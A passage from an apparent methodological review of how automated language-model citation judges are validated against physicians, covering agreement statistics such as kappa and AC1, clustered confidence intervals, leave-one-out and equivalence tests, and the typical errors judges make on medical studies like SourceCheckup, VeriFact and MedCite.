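Kappa can be low even when two raters agree on almost everything, which critics call the kappa paradox. In *The Paradoxes of Agreement Coefficients*, Gwet (2013) discusses an example that Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, had used to defend such results. Two doctors test the same 1,000 people for a rare disease. Each finds one case, but in different people, so they agree on 998 results and kappa is just below zero. Krippendorff thought this was right, because a test that never produces an agreed case is "totally unreliable". Gwet replied that a coefficient of agreement should reflect the doctors' clear agreement on 998 of 1,000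 results. He argued that whether the test can find a rare disease is a separate question for other statistics.

Gwet's handbook chapter *Constructing Agreement Coefficients* gives the reasoning behind AC1. Raters classify textbook cases with little or no error and guess only when a case is hard, so they can agree by chance only on hard cases. Kappa's chance term treats every label as if the raters had chosen it independently. This criticism of kappa is fair, because a physician who reads that a guideline gives a dose of 81 mg is not guessing, however common the label "supported" may be.

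Experimental evidence also supports Gwet. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had over 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. Because the researchers had set the lengths, they knew the right answers and could estimate how much agreement came from guessing. They grouped the answers into 384 sessions of 100 paired ratings and compared each coefficient with the true reliability, meaning the agreement left after removing the guesses. Percent agreement predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84% of its variation, followed by AC1 at 72%. Kappa accounted for 31%. When the right answers were split 99 to 1, true reliability averaged 0.56, AC1 0.62 and kappa 0.04.

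AC1 may also be more stable in small samples. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations with several raters and two labels in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than versions of kappa did.

Vach and Gerke (2023) make the main case against AC1 in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*. They note that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2q(1 − q), is the probability that two independent raters with the same label frequencies would *disagree*. As one label becomes more common, chance agreement rises but this term falls, so AC1 subtracts less when there is more chance agreement to remove. In their example, two raters each choose "positive" for 90% of cases and agree on 80% of them. This is the lowest agreement possible with those frequencies, because the raters never both choose "negative" for the same case. Kappa is −0.11, while AC1 is 0.76.

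Table B shows the same problem. A judge that rejected 8.5% of pairs at random would, on average, agree with the physicians on 87.4% of pairs and have an AC1 of 0.86, compared with 0.87 for Judge B.

The derivation of AC1 helps explain this. Gwet assumes that a rater who guesses is equally likely to choose either label, so chance agreement is half the probability that at least one rater guessed. Nobody can observe that probability, so he approximates it as 4q(1 − q), on the idea that evenly split labels may be a sign of guessing. This approximation implies that the judge, the physicians or both guessed on 82% of pairs in Table A and 25% in Table B. Nothing in the tables suggests so much guessing in Table A, and Gwet himself argued that raters guess on only a small fraction of cases.

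Zhao and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the matter for citation judges. True reliability was about the same however the right answers were split, which suggests that people, unlike a lenient judge, did not favor the more common answer. If only 1% of pairs were unsupported, a lenient judge could miss all of them and lose only one percentage point of overall agreement, which is what Zhao and colleagues tried to predict.

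A citation judge is meant to find the uncommon label, so Krippendorff's objection applies fully. In his reply, Gwet accepts that finding rare cases needs its own statistic, and the detection rate is that statistic. Chung and colleagues chose AC1 as VeriFact's secondary measure because it is relatively insensitive to label imbalance. AC1 avoids kappa's sharp drop when labels are imbalanced, but it rises as the imbalance grows. Researchers who report AC1 should also report kappa and the detection rate. They should not describe AC1 in Landis and Koch's terms, because judge B would then be rated "almost perfect".

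Collot and colleagues reject kappa for a different reason. They consider correcting for chance irrelevant when the true labels are known, because the goal is then accuracy rather than consistency between raters. Physicians' reference labels are close to true labels but contain errors. Kappa is still useful for comparing the judge with individual physicians, because neither's labels are assumed to be correct.

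### A judge that accepts every pair

A simple test of any statistic is to calculate it for a judge that always answers "supported".

| Always "supported" | Table A's pairs | Table B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 70% | 95% |
| AC1 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Detection rate | 0% | 0% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 0% |

This useless judge beats judge B on Table B's pairs in both percent agreement (95% against 88.5%) and AC1 (0.95 against 0.87), but it does clearly worse than judge A on Table A's pairs. So 88.5% agreement is respectable when 30% of pairs are unsupported and poor when 5% are, and readers need the label frequencies to interpret it.

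Something similar can happen with human annotators. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), two people checked samples of a model's output, most of which was correct. In some samples, one annotator gave every item the same label, and kappa was 0.000 while AC1 stayed high. The researchers interpreted the high AC1 as evidence of strong reliability. The annotator may well have been right about nearly every item, but identical labels can't show whether they would have noticed an error.

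### Confidence intervals

Each of these statistics needs an interval. If all pairs were independent, judge A's detection rate of 77% would have a 95% interval of about 68% to 83%. Judge B's rate of 20% comes from only 20 pairs, so its interval would be wider, about 8% to 42%. In Goo and colleagues' comparison of checkers, the interval for agreement on "unsupported" was 0.08 to 0.50.

Pairs from the same answer are not independent, so the true intervals are usually wider. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect on benchmarks whose questions come in groups. On DROP, where many questions share one passage, the standard error that allowed for the groups was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. For percent agreement, the evaluator scores each pair 1 if the judge and the physicians agree and 0 if they don't, and then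 calculates approximately

standard error = √(sum over answers of Dₐ²) ÷ N

where Dₐ is the total, over all pairs in answer a, of the pair's score minus the average score. If errors cluster in a few answers, the deviations in those answers add up before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger.

Kappa and the detection rate are ratios whose denominators also vary from sample to sample, so it is easier to use the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. Suppose the 400 pairs come from 100 answers:

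1. Draw 100 answers at random with replacement, and keep all the pairs in each. An answer drawn twice counts as two answers.
2. Recalculate the four counts and every statistic.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. For each statistic, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results as the 95% interval.

The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function that resamples whole groups in this way. If several models answered the same question, their answers may cite the same pages, so the evaluator should resample questions. To compare two judges on the same pairs, the evaluator can calculate the difference in their agreement with the physicians in each resample, then use those differences to form a confidence interval.

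Resampling whole groups doesn't always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of how well models propose research ideas, had 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups of six. Resampling groups made the intervals 11% to 27% wider than resampling single comparisons, but didn't change the ranking of the models. Leung and colleagues resampled pairs individually, although all the pairs came from one report, so their intervals may be too narrow.

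The method works poorly with few groups, and worse when the outcome is rare. *GYROval* (2026) cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which had 20 items, one effect had a p-value of 0.025 by the standard formula and 0.18 by the bootstrap, because the rare outcome hardly varied in a few resamples. A set like Table B could have the same problem. If its 20 unsupported pairs all came from five of the 100 answers, about 12 of the 2,000 resamples would contain no unsupported pairs, so their detection rate would be undefined. More resamples wouldn't help, because the evaluator would still have unsupported pairs from only five answers.

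### The minimum to report

A reader can work out most of these statistics from the four counts, so a published validation should start with them. At a minimum, it should include:

- the full table of the judge's labels against the reference labels, before any merging of labels, along with the sampling method and any weights;
- the number of answers, pairs and unsupported pairs;
- the detection rate and false-alarm rate, with intervals from resampling whole answers and a plain statement of which label counts as positive;
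- specific agreement on "unsupported", and the share of rejections that were right at the support rate expected in real use;
- percent agreement next to the figure for a judge that accepts every pair, with kappa beside AC1 if the researchers use AC1;
- the physicians' agreement with one another on each label, before any discussion or adjudication.

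## Comparing the judge with individual physicians

No judge can match every reference label, because the physicians who produced the labels don't always agree. Researchers therefore compare the judge's agreement with physicians to the physicians' agreement among themselves. Stanford HAI called SourceCheckup's judge "surprisingly reliable" because it agreed with the physician consensus more often than the physicians agreed with each other. Chung and colleagues suggested that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. Both comparisons give the judge an advantage, because they score it against a majority vote but each physician against individual colleagues.

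### SourceCheckup's agreement figures

Wu and colleagues drew the 284 pairs in SourceCheckup's main test from GPT-4's answers to questions based on Mayo Clinic pages and Reddit posts. The judge matched the three doctors' majority label on 88.0% of pairs, while two doctors matched each other on 85.2% on average. The preprint also gives the agreement between every two raters:

| | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Doctor 3 | Majority |
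|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | – | 88% | 83% | 93% |
| Doctor 2 | 88% | – | 85% | 95% |
| Doctor 3 | 83% | 85% | – | 90% |
| Judge | 85% | 88% | 81% | 88% |

GPT-4 had also written these answers, so it might have judged them too leniently. To check, Wu and colleagues had it judge 100 pairs from Claude v2.1, and it matched the doctors on 89%. This makes a large bias less likely, but with so few pairs, the true agreement on Claude's answers could be anywhere from about 6 points lower to 8 points higher than on GPT-4's. Overall agreement is also a weak test of favoritism, because GPT-4 could wrongly pass more of its own answers and wrongly fail more of Claude's, yet agree with the doctors equally often on both.

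In the separate check described earlier, doctors confirmed 105 of 110 rejections, but that check doesn't measure what share of unsupported statements the judge catches, because it covered only rejected statements. Suppose that the judge rejects 300 of 1,000 statements and is right about 286 of them. It has caught 95% of the unsupported statements if 2% of the 700 accepted statements are unsupported, but only 73% if 15% are.

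### Why a majority is easier to match

A majority vote removes some of the individual doctors' mistakes, so a competent fourth doctor would usually agree with the majority more often than with any one colleague. The fourth doctor's rate of agreement with the majority is the rate to compare with the judge's 88.0%.

The published figures put limits on what that rate could be. Suppose that a randomly chosen doctor would call a certain pair supported with probability π, and let a = π(1 − π). Then, for that pair:

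chance that two doctors disagree = 2a

chance that a fourth doctor disagrees with the majority of three = a + 4a²

Averaged over all statement-source pairs, doctors matched each other 85.3% of the time (the average of the rounded figures in the table), so they disagreed about 14.7% of the time. How often a fourth doctor would match the majority of the other three depends on where the disagreements fall. If every pair is equally likely to divide the doctors, the fourth would match the majority 90.5% of the time. If the doctors agree perfectly on most pairs and their answers on the rest are effectively coin tosses, the majority is no more reliable than one doctor, and the rate stays at 85.3%.

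The judge's 88.0% is in the middle of this range. The comparison with 85.2% can't show whether the judge is slightly better or slightly worse than a fourth doctor.

Comparing the judge directly with individual doctors avoids this problem. The judge agreed with individual doctors 84.7% of the time on average, while the doctors agreed with one another 85.3% of the time, so the judge's apparent lead of almost three points becomes a deficit of 0.6 points.

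The doctors matched the majority 92.7% of the time on average, well above the judge, but this comparison is unfair to the judge because each doctor's own vote counts toward the majority. When the other two doctors disagree, the third casts the deciding vote and so always matches the majority.

The matrix also shows how the judge did on easy pairs, where the doctors agreed, and hard pairs, where they split. With two labels and three doctors, every vote is either unanimous or 2–1, so the table implies that about 222 of the 284 votes were unanimous. The judge matched the majority on roughly 92% of the unanimous pairs and 73% of the split ones, which means it disagreed on about 17 pairs of each kind. These counts could be off by a few because the published percentages are rounded.

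Disagreements on the split pairs are weak evidence against the judge, since one of the doctors agreed with it each time. The other 17 disagreements are more worrying, because the judge contradicted three doctors who all agreed. An evaluator should read every such pair. In some, the doctors may all have relied on the same background knowledge, but most are probably the judge's mistakes.

### Leaving one physician out

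A fairer test removes one doctor from the panel and uses the other two to score both that doctor and the judge. Neither then has a vote in the reference label. With only two doctors left, the simplest approach is to use the pairs on which they agree. The full set of labels would allow an exact calculation, but SourceCheckup's matrix is enough for a close estimate:

| Doctor left out | Pairs on which the other two agree | Left-out doctor matches them | Judge matches them |
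|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 85% | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 83% | 94.0% | 89.8% |
| Doctor 3 | 88% | 88.6% | 91.5% |

The judge does better than Doctor 3, slightly worse than Doctor 1, and clearly worse than Doctor 2. Averaging the doctors' results would hide these differences. A hospital would lose some accuracy by switching from Doctor 2 to the judge, but might gain some by switching from Doctor 3.

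With three physicians, comparing one with the other two means dropping the statement-source pairs on which those two disagree, so the comparison measures performance mainly on the clearer cases. If there are five or more physicians, the evaluator can compare each one with the majority of the others and keep almost all the pairs.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the leave-one-out idea into a formal procedure called the alternative annotator test. It is meant to establish whether a model can stand in for a human annotator, and it needs at least three annotators. For support labels, it works as follows:

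1. Leave out one physician. For each pair, calculate the share of the remaining physicians that the left-out physician matches, and the share that the judge matches.
2. Give the pair to whichever of the two has the higher share. A tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of pairs that each wins, and test whether the judge's win rate is less than ε below the physician's.
4. Repeat this for every physician, with a correction for running several tests.
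5. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the physicians.

The allowance ε is included because a physician's time costs far more than a model's. Calderon and colleagues suggest setting it to 0.2 when the annotators are experts, which lets the judge's win rate be up to 20 percentage points lower than the physician's.

Calculated from SourceCheckup's rounded figures, the judge's win rate is about 1 point below Doctor 1's, 3.5 points below Doctor 2's and 2.5 points above Doctor 3's. Treating the pairs as independent gives 95% intervals for these differences of roughly −5 to 3, −7 to 0 and −2 to 7 points. The judge would therefore pass easily against all three doctors with an allowance of 20 points. With an allowance of 5 points, it would clearly pass only against Doctor 3.

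An allowance of 20 points is far too large for checking citations. If 10% of pairs are unsupported, a judge that accepts every pair can do worse than a careful physician on only about that 10%, so it could pass the test without catching any unsupported statements. An evaluator could use a much smaller allowance, or run the test separately on the pairs that the remaining physicians call unsupported.

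### Testing for equivalence

Wu and colleagues reported no significant difference between the judge's labels and the doctors' majority labels (p = 0.21). But a non-significant result doesn't show that the two are equivalent, because the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. If such a result counted as proof of equivalence, a smaller validation would make it easier to declare the judge as good as a doctor.

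The unpaired t-test that Wu and colleagues used on the labels adds to the problem, because it compares how often the judge and the majority chose "supported", not whether they chose it for the same pairs. The two disagreed on 34 pairs. If these had been 17 false passes and 17 false alarms, both would have called the same number of pairs supported and the p-value would have been 1.

An unpaired test also does not account for both sides having labeled the same pairs. If the judge had instead made 24 false passes and 10 false alarms, and about half of the pairs were supported, the unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.24. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs on which the two sides disagree, would give 0.02 and so would detect that the judge was too lenient.

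To show that the judge is about as good as a physician, the evaluator should choose a margin, the largest shortfall that would be acceptable in practice, before looking at the results. The judge is *non-inferior* if the whole confidence interval for the difference (judge minus physician) lies above the negative of that margin, and *equivalent* if the interval also lies below the positive margin. A small sample makes the interval wider, so both are harder to show.

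In SourceCheckup, the judge's average agreement with single doctors was 0.7 points lower than the doctors' agreement with each other. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would be about −3.9 to 2.6 points, and the judge would be equivalent to a doctor within a margin of 5 points. If errors within an answer were correlated as strongly as guessed earlier, the interval would be about −5.1 to 3.8 points, which extends just past the margin, so the test would not show equivalence.

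SourceCheckup's judge probably performed about as well as a typical doctor on the panel, though it may have been a few points worse. An evaluator needs a separate margin for the detection rate, because overall agreement can be high even when the judge misses errors.

### Whether the doctors saw the verdict

All of these estimates assume that the doctors labeled the pairs without seeing the judge's decision. It seems more likely that they saw it. The preprint's account of their task, discussed earlier, suggests that they did, and Wu and colleagues don't mention hiding the decision, although a figure caption describes the doctors deciding for themselves whether each pair was supported.

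If the doctors saw the judge's verdicts, the comparison would favor the judge, because their agreement with the judge would rise more than their agreement with one another. Suppose that any two raters, whether doctors or the judge, would agree on 80% of pairs if they worked blind, and that a doctor who sees the verdict adopts it a fifth of the time. Agreement between the judge and a doctor would then rise to 84%, and agreement between two doctors to about 81%. That three-point gap is much larger than the 0.7 points that separated the judge from the doctors, so even slight deference could have hidden a real shortfall in the judge's agreement with doctors.

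### VeriFact's figures

VeriFact avoids this weakness. Its labeling screen showed clinicians the statement, the instructions and the three possible labels, but no verdict from the system. The study is also much larger, and covers both model-written and clinician-written summaries:

| Summary written by | Unit checked | Clinicians with each other | Best VeriFact setting with the final labels |
|---|---|---|---|
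| Model | Single-claim statements | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Model | Sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Clinician | Single-claim statements | 73.3% | 64.9% |
| Clinician | Sentences | 66.6% | 66.8% |

The abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% on sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% on single-claim statements. When both are measured on the same unit, they are nearly tied on statements, and VeriFact leads by eight percentage points on sentences.

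The reference is again a majority vote, so the earlier calculation at least roughly applies to the model-written summaries, where clinicians seldom used two of the three labels. Another clinician would match the final labels on about 88.5% to 93% of the single-claim statements, and VeriFact is at the bottom of that range. On sentences, the range is about 85% to 90%, and VeriFact is above it, which is evidence that it matched the panel better than another clinician would have.

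VeriFact's agreement with the clinicians may be weak evidence of its ability to find errors. Model-written summaries contained few unsupported statements, because the model had worked from the same notes that the clinicians used to check it. On single-claim statements, the clinicians had 88.5% agreement and an AC1 of 0.88. Both figures are possible only if one label received more than 90% of the votes, and that label must have been "supported". A judge that accepted every statement would therefore probably have matched the final labels at least as often as VeriFact's best setting did. The same may be true of sentences, but the figures are rounded too much to tell.

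VeriFact did worse on summaries written by clinicians. The clinicians had talked to patients and colleagues and had read notes from other wards and clinics, while the research database held mainly intensive-care notes and radiology and cardiology reports. Many true statements therefore had no support in the available record. On single-claim statements, VeriFact matched the final labels 8 percentage points less often than clinicians matched each other, even though a majority label should be easier to match than one clinician's. On sentences the two rates were nearly equal, so VeriFact probably did worse than clinicians there too, given the easier comparison.

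Part of the problem was telling "not supported" from "not addressed". With those labels merged, VeriFact's best agreement on clinician-written text was 79.2% for statements and 78.5% for sentences. These figures can't be compared with the clinicians' 73.3% and 66.6%, which are for all three labels and would also have risen if the two labels had been merged.

VeriFact's results on clinician-written summaries may be a better guide to judging chatbot citations than its results on model-written summaries, where unsupported statements were far rarer than in chatbot answers. SourceCheckup found no support for about 30% of statements even from GPT-4 with web search.

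### Agreement on "not supported"

The three clinicians seemed to agree very poorly on unsupported statements. Agreement was only 31% to 34% for statements and sentences that at least one of them had labeled "not supported", compared with 66% to 89% for those that at least one had labeled "supported". Every disagreement had to include a label of "not supported" or "not addressed", because three clinicians who all choose "supported" agree. Chung and colleagues' conclusion that most disagreements arose where someone had chosen one of those two labels was therefore true by definition.

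Much of the drop comes from how the subset was selected. The subset leaves out every statement that all three clinicians called supported, which is where most of the agreement was, and keeps every statement that even one clinician mistakenly marked "not supported". In a 2–1 vote, only one of the three pairs of clinicians agrees, so the agreement score is always one third.

Suppose that three clinicians independently label 1,000 statements as supported or unsupported, that 50 of the statements are unsupported, and that each clinician is right 95% of the time on both kinds. Any two clinicians then agree on 90.5% of all statements. About 186 statements receive at least one "unsupported" vote, but only 43 of these receive three. Within this group, two clinicians agree 49% of the time. Restricting the comparison to these statements lowers agreement by more than 40 points, although the clinicians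 are equally accurate on both kinds.

VeriFact's figures were lower still, so selection doesn't explain everything. The published totals imply that all three clinicians chose "not supported" for only about 220 of the 3,402 items that received at least one such vote. Specific agreement, a fairer measure, must have been between about 17% and 51% for "not supported", depending on how the 2–1 votes were divided.

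Clinicians therefore found this label hard to apply consistently. The instructions may be part of the reason. "Not supported" included partly supported statements, and "not addressed" meant that the record didn't mention the statement, so a clinician could reasonably choose either label when a detail was missing from the record.

### Choosing the best settings

VeriFact's figures come from the best of 72 combinations of settings: three search methods, four numbers of retrieved facts, three ways of arranging the facts, and a choice between the current admission and the whole record. Chung and colleagues scored every combination against the clinicians' final labels and reported the highest scores. They do not describe testing the best combination on a separate group of patients.

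The highest of many scores tends to be partly luck. The effect here is probably small, because the results followed a regular pattern in which retrieving more facts usually helped, and the best combinations scored within a point or two of each other. The two headline figures, 88.8% on single-claim statements and 92.7% on sentences, also come from different settings. The first combination arranged the facts by date and scored 92.1% on sentences. The second arranged them by relevance and scored 86.0% on statements.

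With the worst combination of settings, VeriFact scored only 60.6% on single-claim statements from model-written summaries. Anyone who uses VeriFact with a different record system will have to choose the settings again, and should choose them using one group of patients and report results on another.

Chung and colleagues published the journal version in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. According to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026), the journal version gives VeriFact's agreement as 93.2%, half a point above the preprint's best figure, and still compares it with the clinicians' 88.5%. The later data release has 220 fewer statements than the preprint, so changes to the dataset may explain some of the difference. HLTH also reports that the researchers think automated checking can be more consistent than manual review. Running VeriFact several times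 on the same summaries would be a better test of consistency, because agreement with a majority depends on both consistency and accuracy.

### MedCite's check by doctors

In MedCite, which adds PubMed citations to medical answers, the judges fell clearly short of the human annotators. Wang and colleagues compared eight models with doctors on the two tasks behind citation recall and citation precision: judging all of a statement's citations together, and judging each one alone. The table shows Cohen's kappa for six of the models and for the annotators:

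| | All citations together | Each citation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| UltraMedical | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| SciFive-MedNLI | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| JSL-MedPhi2 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Annotators with each other | 0.83 | 0.66 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that their automatic evaluation correlates well with expert judgment. That conclusion seems too strong, since even the best judge was 0.21 below the annotators on the first task and 0.12 below on the second. They also used the same labels to pick the best judge for each task and to score it.

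Surprisingly, two small general-purpose models ranked above GPT-4o, while the three models specialized for medicine mostly did badly. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small general models may have seen more medical literature in training, but could not check this.

Different instructions may account for some of the gap between the judges and the doctors. The doctors' guideline had a rule for statements more specific than their source. If an article discussed a class of treatments and the statement named one treatment in that class, the citation could count as partial support at most. The judges' prompts defined the labels only briefly and had no such rule. A model that accepted a named treatment based on evidence about its class would therefore have followed its instructions but disagreed with the doctors. Giving the judges the doctors' guideline would show how much of the gap comes from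 the models themselves.

### Other physician validations

In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of cancer research summaries, experts compared individual facts with an article's title and abstract, which is close to citation checking. Agreement among the experts was only 0.36 to 0.43, depending on the set of summaries. A panel of five language models reached a kappa of 0.67 with the expert panel when a fact needed votes from four of the five models to pass.

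This doesn't show that a model outperforms an expert, because pooling reduces the noise on both sides of the second comparison but not in the first. The four-vote threshold was also the one that gave the highest agreement on the same facts. False passes became rarer as more models took part in the check, which is the more useful finding for a citation judge. A hospital worried about wrong doses could require several models to accept a citation, though this would cause more false alarms.

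*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* tested whether a jury of several language models was non-inferior to a single expert, which is a better statistical design than relying on a non-significant difference. Physicians listed the key facts that a summary of a hospital stay should contain, and seven physicians decided by majority vote whether each fact was present. The jury's agreement with that majority reached a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert, and the test showed non-inferiority (p < 0.001).

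The result is good evidence that a jury of models can replace one physician in checking whether a summary contains a listed fact. But deciding whether a guideline supports every detail of a statement is harder, and a jury of models has the same advantage over one physician that a panel of doctors has. To justify using a single model as a citation judge, an evaluator would need to run the same test with that model alone, on pairs of statements and sources.

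## Where automated judges err

A judge can agree with physicians about as often as they agree with one another and still regularly misjudge one kind of statement, such as one that changes the number in a dose. Researchers look for these weaknesses by reading the statement-source pairs that the judge got wrong and sorting the errors by cause.

*AttributionBench* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2024) examined 321 of GPT-3.5's errors, though that model is now several generations old. The model judged pairs of statements and sources from seven collections of questions and answers, mostly on general topics, and reasoned step by step before giving each verdict.

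| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The model missed or misread a detail, or failed to make a simple inference | 66.0% |
| The claim or evidence was ambiguous or incomplete | 15.6% |
| The human label did not fit the evidence shown to the model | 11.2% |
| Other causes, such as arithmetic or a misunderstanding of the task | 7.2% |

For four of the seven collections, the researchers picked equal numbers of false passes and false alarms, so the shares don't show how often each error would occur in use. The largest category also mixes different failures. In 43% of that category's false passes, the model overlooked a detail in the claim, and in 41% it made a connection the evidence didn't justify. For example, it accepted a claim that a man had become a traitor to his party, although the evidence suggested only that he had fallen out of favor.

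In 2023, Yue and colleagues found a similar mix of errors by GPT-4. Their percentages correspond to 36 errors. Eleven involved fine details such as numbers and dates, eight involved misunderstanding the labels, and five involved numerical comparisons, such as "equal to" versus "approximately equal to". In the other twelve, GPT-4 ignored context in the source and may have relied on its own knowledge.

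### Partial support and shared topics

Thakur and colleagues listed three recurring errors by GPT-4o in the TREC 2024 study, including choosing "partial support" when a passage shared the statement's theme but supported none of it. Models tested for *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese dataset of medical claims, made the same mistake. One claim gave the normal range of AST, an enzyme measured in blood tests. The evidence explained what AST does but gave no range, and the models still labeled the claim "partially supported".

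This error does no harm if only full support counts as a pass. Mistaking partial support for full support is more dangerous. The TREC counts imply that GPT-4o chose "full support" for about 40% of the pairs that assessors had labeled "partial support", though some of those labels were probably wrong.

The quotes that Zhang and colleagues collected fully supported 37.1% of Claude Opus 5's claims and 75.6% of GPT-5.4's. They at least partly supported 97.7% and 98.3%, respectively. A judge that treated partial support as full would therefore overlook nearly all the details missing from the quotes and make the two models look almost equally good.

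Unsupported statements are also harder to catch when the cited source is on the same topic. Goo and colleagues used a small checker to estimate the probability that a passage supports a statement. Unsupported pairs made from irrelevant passages in the same paper scored 0.20 on average. Pairs from SciFact, a set of scientific claims with human labels, scored 0.50 when the passage was on topic but did not support the claim. An evaluator who tests a judge on randomly mismatched sources will overestimate how well it catches real citation errors.

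Some apparent errors come from disagreement about what counts as partial support. Jin and colleagues describe a claim that four treatments reduce the symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, paired with a source that covered two of them. The reference label was neutral, while their checker, Med-V1, chose partial agreement. In *MedFact*, a claim listed meditation, yoga and deep breathing as ways to manage stress, and the evidence covered only meditation. *MedFact* labeled this claim "supported" and counted the answer "partially supported" as an error. The two datasets labeled nearly the same situation differently, and in both cases the model's answer fits the usual definition of partial support better than the reference label does.

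### Missed and altered details

GPT-4o's second recurring error in the TREC study was to miss information at the end of a sentence and label the whole sentence as fully supported. As a hypothetical medical example, a sentence might say that a drug lowers blood pressure and is safe in pregnancy, but cite a trial that measured only blood pressure. Splitting the sentence into two statements would avoid this error. No later study seems to have tested whether newer models still make it.

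Newer models seem much better at noticing altered facts. The eight judges that Leung and colleagues compared rejected about 86% of claims with the subtlest planted errors, which included understated figures, wrong attributions and mixtures of true and false details. They rejected nearly all claims that had been turned into their opposites.

However, these rates may make the judges look more accurate than they are. The researchers altered about 60% of the claims, but only 18.4% of all pairs were supported, so more than half of the unaltered claims must have lacked support too. A judge could therefore have rejected an altered claim without noticing the alteration, because the source did not support the original claim either.

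A test on cardiology guidelines, which are full of thresholds and graded recommendations, found a different problem. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then checked each claim against passages retrieved from four European guidelines. The researchers reviewed all 606 claims that it had rejected on the first pass:

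| Finding on review | Rejected claims |
|---|---|
| The claim was a genuine error | 284 |
| The checker was wrong | 235 |
| The claim differed from the guideline because of another source | 50 |
| The claim matched a different version of the guideline | 37 |

The checker was wrong in 39% of its rejections. A citation judge would be right to reject the 37 claims from other versions, because support depends on the text it receives. An internist who reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts put the error rate among accepted claims at 3.2% (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%). A clinician using this checker would therefore see far more false alarms than its low rate of missed errors might suggest. The checker used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, older model, and a current one might do better on the same claims.

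### Synonyms and near-synonyms

The third error Thakur and colleagues list is confusing words with similar meanings. GPT-4o, for example, failed to distinguish police from security specialists. In medicine, a judge making this error might accept a source about heart attacks as support for a statement about cardiac arrest. In a heart attack, a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart, while in cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping. People often confuse the two in everyday speech, but their treatments differ.

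More recent studies describe the opposite error, in which models treat two expressions with the same meaning as different. The models in *MedFact* often failed to match a disease's formal name with its common one. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) found a related problem when they used GPT-5.4-mini to check AI-written health conclusions against Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on a clinical question. On 129 facts that doctors had also checked, the model's best setting matched about 83% of the final labels.

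GPT-5.4-mini rejected a source that both doctors accepted as support. The statement was that antibiotics don't meaningfully shorten longer-term symptoms in children with acute respiratory infections or rhinosinusitis, an inflammation of the nose and sinuses. The cited review found that antibiotics did no better than placebo against persistent symptoms of the common cold. The model rejected it because it named a different condition and didn't use the words "longer-term symptom duration".

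Jung and colleagues treat this as a failure to recognize medical equivalents, but the judge's objection has some merit. Colds and rhinosinusitis overlap but are not identical, and the doctors' instructions required the source to match the statement's scope. A physician can easily connect the two conditions without noticing that this goes beyond the text. The doctors could also read the full review, while the judge received only its abstract and plain-language summary.

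### Cause and certainty

Medical sources often report that two things occur together without showing that one causes the other. Suppose a study finds less liver disease among coffee drinkers, and a chatbot cites it for the statement that coffee prevents liver disease. Even if coffee does protect the liver, the study does not support the statement, because it has not ruled out other explanations.

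Automated judges can catch at least some misreported findings. In Jin and colleagues' review of clinical guidelines, Med-V1 flagged a sentence that called childhood obesity the most common risk factor for cardiovascular and metabolic disease. The cited article found a weak negative association between childhood body mass index and metabolic measures after adjustment for body mass index. According to another guideline, exercise before knee replacement improves physical function 12 weeks after surgery, but the cited pilot trial found no lasting benefit.

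These examples don't show how many such misreadings Med-V1 missed, because Jin and colleagues reviewed only sentences it had flagged. Leung and colleagues planted reversed causes, overgeneralizations and exaggerated effects, but didn't report a detection rate for each. A reversed cause is also easier to notice than a change from "was associated with" to "reduces". Nobody appears to know how often current judges miss that smaller change in medical statements.

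Automated judges can wrongly reject hedged statements. Jung and colleagues describe a statement that extra physical rehabilitation, added to the usual amount, "may provide added benefits" after a stroke. The text under review reported that higher doses of therapy generally gave better movement in the later stages of recovery. One doctor accepted this because "may" makes the statement so weak. The other doctor and GPT-5.4-mini rejected it because the text didn't mention adding therapy to usual care. Jung and colleagues count the model's rejection as an error, although one of their two doctors agreed with it. Accepting a firm statement from a hedged source would be more harmful, but their examples don't include that mistake.

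### Evidence that the judge cannot see

A judge that sees one source at a time will fail a statement that needs two, such as the invented example comparing haemochromatosis in men and women. In the TREC study, such a sentence could not have received full credit, because GPT-4o and the assessors saw only the first passage it cited. A stronger model would not help unless the evaluator also showed it the second source.

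Long documents cause similar errors. Goo and colleagues found that when they checked only a fixed opening portion of each passage, several times as many statements appeared unsupported, so their software moved a window across the whole passage. Chung and colleagues found that retrieving more facts also improved VeriFact's performance. Neither experiment tested whether a current model misses evidence in the middle of a guideline it receives in full.

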